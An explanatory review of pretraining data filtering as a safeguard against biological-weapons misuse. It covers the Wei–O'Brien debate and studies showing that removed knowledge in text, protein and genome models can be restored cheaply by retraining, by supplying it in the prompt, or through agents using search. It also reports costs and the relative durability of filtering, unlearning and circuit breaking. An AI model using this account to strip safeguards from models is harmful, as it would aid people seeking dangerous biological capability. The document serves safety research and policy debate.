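In biology and chemistry, people disagree about how much data a filter has to remove before it makes a model safer. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into pretraining filters for chemical and biological weapons and decided they were not the right fit. Wei acknowledged the appeal of a model that could not help an attacker who jailbroke it or stole its weights.

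According to Wei, removing only the information directly related to such weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved these results, but doing so would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Wei was not sure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to beneficial research. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use search tools, and preferred Anthropic's classifiers, which the company can update when new attacks appear. Wei would still consider filtering for topics with few legitimate uses, or for papers on how developers control AI systems.

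Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the *Deep Ignorance* paper, welcomed the account but argued that nobody should change their mind about filtering without more detail. O'Brien asked, among other things:

- how much related, legitimate knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability
- whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects
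- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks that experts had designed
- whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

A filter can harm permitted uses in two ways. It discards some harmless documents, such as the news stories about Covid-19 that O'Brien's filter caught, and it discards dangerous knowledge that a vaccine researcher also needs. In O'Brien's experience, replacing the discarded documents with extra general biology prevents most of the damage to harmless knowledge. This can make up for the lost news stories and the lost practice in ordinary biology. It can't help the vaccine researcher, because any replacement that taught the same virology would defeat the purpose of the filter.

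The claims in the exchange differ in how much published data supports them.

| Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Wei: narrow filtering has small effects | None from the experiments Wei described. In Anthropic's 2025 study, a filter left two-thirds of the model's margin above chance on weapons questions |
| Wei: effective filtering would remove a great deal of biology and chemistry | No published measurement. The 2025 study found that overly aggressive filtering hurt ordinary chemistry and biology most |
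| O'Brien: a filter can bring a model close to chance on dangerous biology without notable harm to general biology | Test scores in *Deep Ignorance*, for models with 6.9 billion parameters |
| O'Brien: replacing removed text with general biology prevents most of the damage | O'Brien's report of the same project, with no figures in the exchange |

Wei and O'Brien could both be right, because they had different goals. O'Brien's team wanted a fairly small model to fail a test of facts. Anthropic wants a much more capable model to give no real help to someone building a weapon, even when the model can search for information. A participant in the discussion said, without giving data, that Anthropic had already filtered some of this material for Claude Opus 4. According to the participant, the aim was to keep the model below the risk level at which the company requires stronger safeguards, but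 the result was inconclusive.

The published tests are also better at detecting broad damage than damage to specialist uses. O'Brien's filtered models lost between 0.1 and 1.7 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that covers 57 subjects. If each subject counted equally, a filter that lowered the virology score by 30 points and left the others unchanged would lower the average by only about half a point. A developer could truthfully report almost no loss of general knowledge even if virologists found the model nearly useless.

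More precise filters remove less harmless text, so they should do less harm to permitted uses. Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data of models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens consistently harmed biology ability less than filtering whole documents. Wei did not say whether Anthropic had filtered tokens or documents. If it filtered documents, its results may overstate the unavoidable loss from filtering. But even token filters reduce general ability further as they become stricter.

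How much loss is acceptable also depends on the alternatives to filtering. Anthropic could reject filtering because it can use classifiers instead. O'Brien pointed out that developers of open-weight models don't have that option. For closed models, O'Brien suggested much the same split as Rathi and Radford, with a filtered model for the public and a less filtered one for registered scientists.

The evidence does not yet show how much ability in legitimate biology a model loses for each reduction in dangerous ability, or how that loss changes as models grow. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power, and hoped to do so later in 2026. O'Brien also wanted Anthropic to publish any such experiments it had already run.

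## Can removed knowledge come back?

Filtering an open-weight model's training data makes the model less useful to biologists, so it is worthwhile only if the missing knowledge is hard to restore. A user can try to restore it by training the model on the subject, putting the information in the prompt, or relying on the model to infer it from what it did learn.

### Retraining a filtered language model

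O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on the WMDP biology papers that had defined the filter's subject. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps (updates to the model's parameters). Safeguards that other teams had added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards.

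The team also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as an honest user might when adapting a model to a new task. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, although the articles had nothing to do with dangerous biology. It leaves the knowledge in the parameters and disrupts the model's use of it, so almost any further training can undo the disruption. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, because those models had much less knowledge of it to recover.

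In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious and concedes that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

Filtering's advantage over other safeguards also depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford took their 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models, and one that had gone through unlearning, and retrained each on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, undoing loss masking took three times as many, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model started with much worse predictions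 than the filtered ones but improved almost at once, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

### Protein and genome models

The most pessimistic results come from models of biological sequences. In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used family of models that predict hidden parts of protein sequences, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some versions on all the available proteins and others on a set without viral ones.

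Filtering worsened predictions about viral proteins and left predictions about other proteins almost unchanged, as its supporters hope. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. One test measured how well a model ranked mutations by their effects, on a scale where 0 means no relation to laboratory measurements and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

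The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor, which cost $47 to $79. Regaining the ability to rank mutations took about a third as much computation. The larger models learned faster but cost more to restore because they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The team thinks the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

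Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that removed knowledge could also be restored in Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data. They retrained it on some of the viruses left out of that data and tested it on a related species they had held back. Within 50 training steps, which took less than one processor-hour, the model predicted the new species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data.

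Recovery did not extend far beyond close relatives. When the team held back a whole genus, the next larger biological group, the model's uncertainty about it fell by around 20% in one case and by no significant amount in another, even with many more training steps. An attacker therefore needs data on something close to the target, though not on the target itself.

### What the attacker has to supply

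The results for text and for proteins differ less than the teams' conclusions suggest, because the computing costs of retraining were similar. The protein researchers estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs, on 305 million tokens, would cost about $50 in processor time, and they describe that many tokens as enough to recover what the filter had removed. O'Brien's team calls filtering durable because other safeguards fail much sooner, while the protein researchers call it fragile because the $80 computing cost in their own experiment would stop almost nobody.

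The protein and text cases differ more in how hard the data is to get. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so the protein researchers reasonably excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. Dangerous text is harder to collect. The WMDP project spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which cover only fairly harmless proxy subjects. The attackers in O'Brien and colleagues' study got the biology papers for free, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a comparable collection. They add that nobody yet knows how the quality of the collection affects the attack's success.

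The documents a developer filters out of a corpus make a good dataset for training the removed knowledge back into a model. O'Brien's team chose not to release the documents it removed, and the protein researchers likewise withheld their excluded sequences and retraining code.

The attacker also needs to know how to retrain a model, but this is becoming less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that language models could increase biosecurity risk by, among other things, helping people remove safeguards from open biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them outright.

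### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

If filtering only leaves a model ignorant of a subject, a developer might also try to make it resistant to learning that subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (EPFL) tried this using medicine as a stand-in for a forbidden subject. They removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, up to a fifth of the corpus, and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents with the objective reversed, to make the model worse at predicting them.

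They then retrained the models on medical papers until each predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
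| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the removed knowledge took about twenty times as much retraining with suppression as with document filtering alone. Unlearning applied after pretraining increased the retraining needed by less than half. Suppression slightly reduced performance on other subjects. In biology, the drop was somewhat larger than with document filtering alone, but smaller than with token filtering.

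Restoring the removed knowledge still takes little data in absolute terms. The papers in O'Brien's collection average about 6,000 tokens each, so an attacker would need about 17 of them to undo document filtering and about 350 to undo suppression. Every method in the study eventually failed. By the end of the attack, the token-filtered models had become about as hard to restore as the suppressed ones when measured on answering medical questions rather than predicting medical text.

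These quantities are far below O'Brien's 305 million tokens, probably because the tests set different standards. A billion-parameter model learns only a modest amount of medicine even from unfiltered text, so a filtered copy has only a small gap to close. The filtered copy can also get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, which would not be enough to answer a specialist's question about a virus.

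Suppression goes beyond data curation because its reversed steps train the model to get worse at predicting the next token. It also makes the filter's errors more harmful. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless document as medical, suppression may teach the model to do badly on harmless text, whereas a plain filter would only have left the document out of training.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

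A user who has the missing information can put it in the prompt instead of retraining the model. To see how well filtered models use such information, O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one paper in their collection. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that experts could answer from memory but other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

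The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered model. Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking did not do well, even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking acts on dangerous text wherever it comes from, while filtering training data cannot stop a model from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt.

None of the safeguards the team tried, alone or together, worked when it retrained the models first and then gave them the open-book test. Retraining weakens the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the information the filter removed.

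The problem is greater for AI agents, models that can use tools such as web search. An agent can find the missing passage and add it to its own prompt, so the user doesn't need to know where to look. This is partly why Anthropic expected filters to lose value.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can supply the dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for questions like those in their test, where a single abstract contains the answer and any careful reader could find it. It is less convincing for tasks that require reading hundreds of papers, reconciling them and spotting which method will fail. An agent could save a person months on such a task, and the open-book test doesn't measure that kind of help.

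A filtered model might do that kind of work badly because it lacks the background an expert uses to judge a paper. Rathi and Radford noticed that their filtered models repeated medical terms from a prompt but almost always misused them. Those models were small, however, and a much larger one might learn enough from a textbook in its prompt. Some protein models also look up related sequences when they run, and the protein researchers warn that filtering may affect such models less than it affected ESM-2.

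### Working out what no document states

A filter can remove every sentence that states a fact and still leave clues to it in other documents. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can assemble such clues during training. They renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of its distance from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. For example, one statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. None of the statements identified the city or gave its location.

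They then asked the model to name the city, without showing it any of the distances. It gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over Paris and four other hidden cities. It could also often pick a typical food of the country from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. An untrained copy that was given up to 200 of the distance statements in its prompt, and was not allowed to reason step by step, essentially failed. The trained model had therefore probably worked out the location during training, not when it was asked.

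GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both. Even so, the team thought in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety. Models have improved a lot since then, so that judgement should be tested again.

Two features of the experiment made the inference easier than it would be from a filtered corpus. The model trained on about 5,000 uniform clues to each city, whereas the clues to a removed fact would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The model also knew much about Paris already and only had to connect a new label to it, while a model trained without virology would have to construct the missing knowledge. In another task, models did learn to state simple rules they had probably not seen before, such as adding 883 to a number, from examples of inputs and outputs, but they struggled with more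 complicated rules.

Later work extends the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training documents to interpret examples that appear later in training. It also reviews experiments in which models learned a behaviour from examples and could then describe it.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tested removal directly and found a surprisingly weak effect. It compared small models trained on full corpora with models trained on the same corpora minus the text that supported particular facts. Out of 7,731 facts, the full models had learned only 52 that the filtered models had not when trained on one corpus, and 261 when trained on a corpus made from Wikipedia. But the full Wikipedia model got only 13.4% of the list right, or roughly 1,040 facts, so 261 is a sizeable share of its correct answers. The questions were multiple-choice,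 and filtering even improved the answers for some types of fact. Guessing and passages the filter missed could therefore explain much of what survived, even if the models inferred none of the removed facts from the remaining text.

### Whether larger models fill the gaps

So far, filtering has had more effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered language models on the removed subjects widened from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford and the protein researchers also saw it widen with model size. If larger models were better at reconstructing what a filter removed, one might expect the gap to narrow.

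A filtered model can still improve with scale while the gap between it and the unfiltered model widens. The largest filtered protein model gained about a third as much ability on viral proteins with scale as its unfiltered counterpart. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger therefore has to track the filtered model's own ability, which can reach that level even as the gap grows. All these models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

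In the protein study, removing one group of viral families from the training data had little effect on the model's predictions about the families that remained. This suggests the models learned each family mostly from its own sequences. But when the researchers trained a filtered model to predict laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones. On viral tests unrelated to that training data, it closed about a third of its original gap to the unfiltered model.

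Wei, Che and colleagues likewise found that the filtered Evo 2 held useful information about viral mutations that its ordinary predictions did not show. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a very simple predictor on its internal activity, using several thousand laboratory measurements. The predictor did about as well as a model trained on viral data. Evo 2 had apparently learned features from other organisms that also apply to viruses, and filtering out viral sequences could not have removed them.

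### A parallel in image generation

Image generators show more clearly how a model can produce something absent from its training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same model on about eight million images each, varying the share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each version 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts meant to draw out unsafe images, then used a classifier to judge the results.

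| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs on adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% (the corpus as collected) | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Complete filtering cut unsafe outputs on adversarial prompts from 28.2% to 18.3%, but the 28.2% figure comes from a corpus to which the researchers had added extra copies of the unsafe images. Compared with the original corpus, the reduction was 4.5 percentage points. Filtering did not measurably lower image quality.

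The filter might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the clean corpus using only images that four separate classifiers all labeled safe. Over all 10,000 prompts, unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the model was probably composing unsafe scenes from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing without having trained on a picture of one.

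Some kinds of content depended more on training examples than others. Nudity and sexual images became much rarer as the unsafe share of the training data fell, while hateful and self-harm images showed no clear trend. A hateful image may be unusual only in how its parts are arranged. The difference between these kinds of content resembles O'Brien's distinction between precise knowledge and tendencies.

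The benefit of filtering also shrank after further training on a small set of attractive photographs, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe outputs from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the model became better at drawing whatever the prompt asked for. O'Brien's filtered language models did not lose the benefit of filtering when they trained on Wikipedia, perhaps because a fact about a virus is harder to assemble from harmless parts than a violent picture is.
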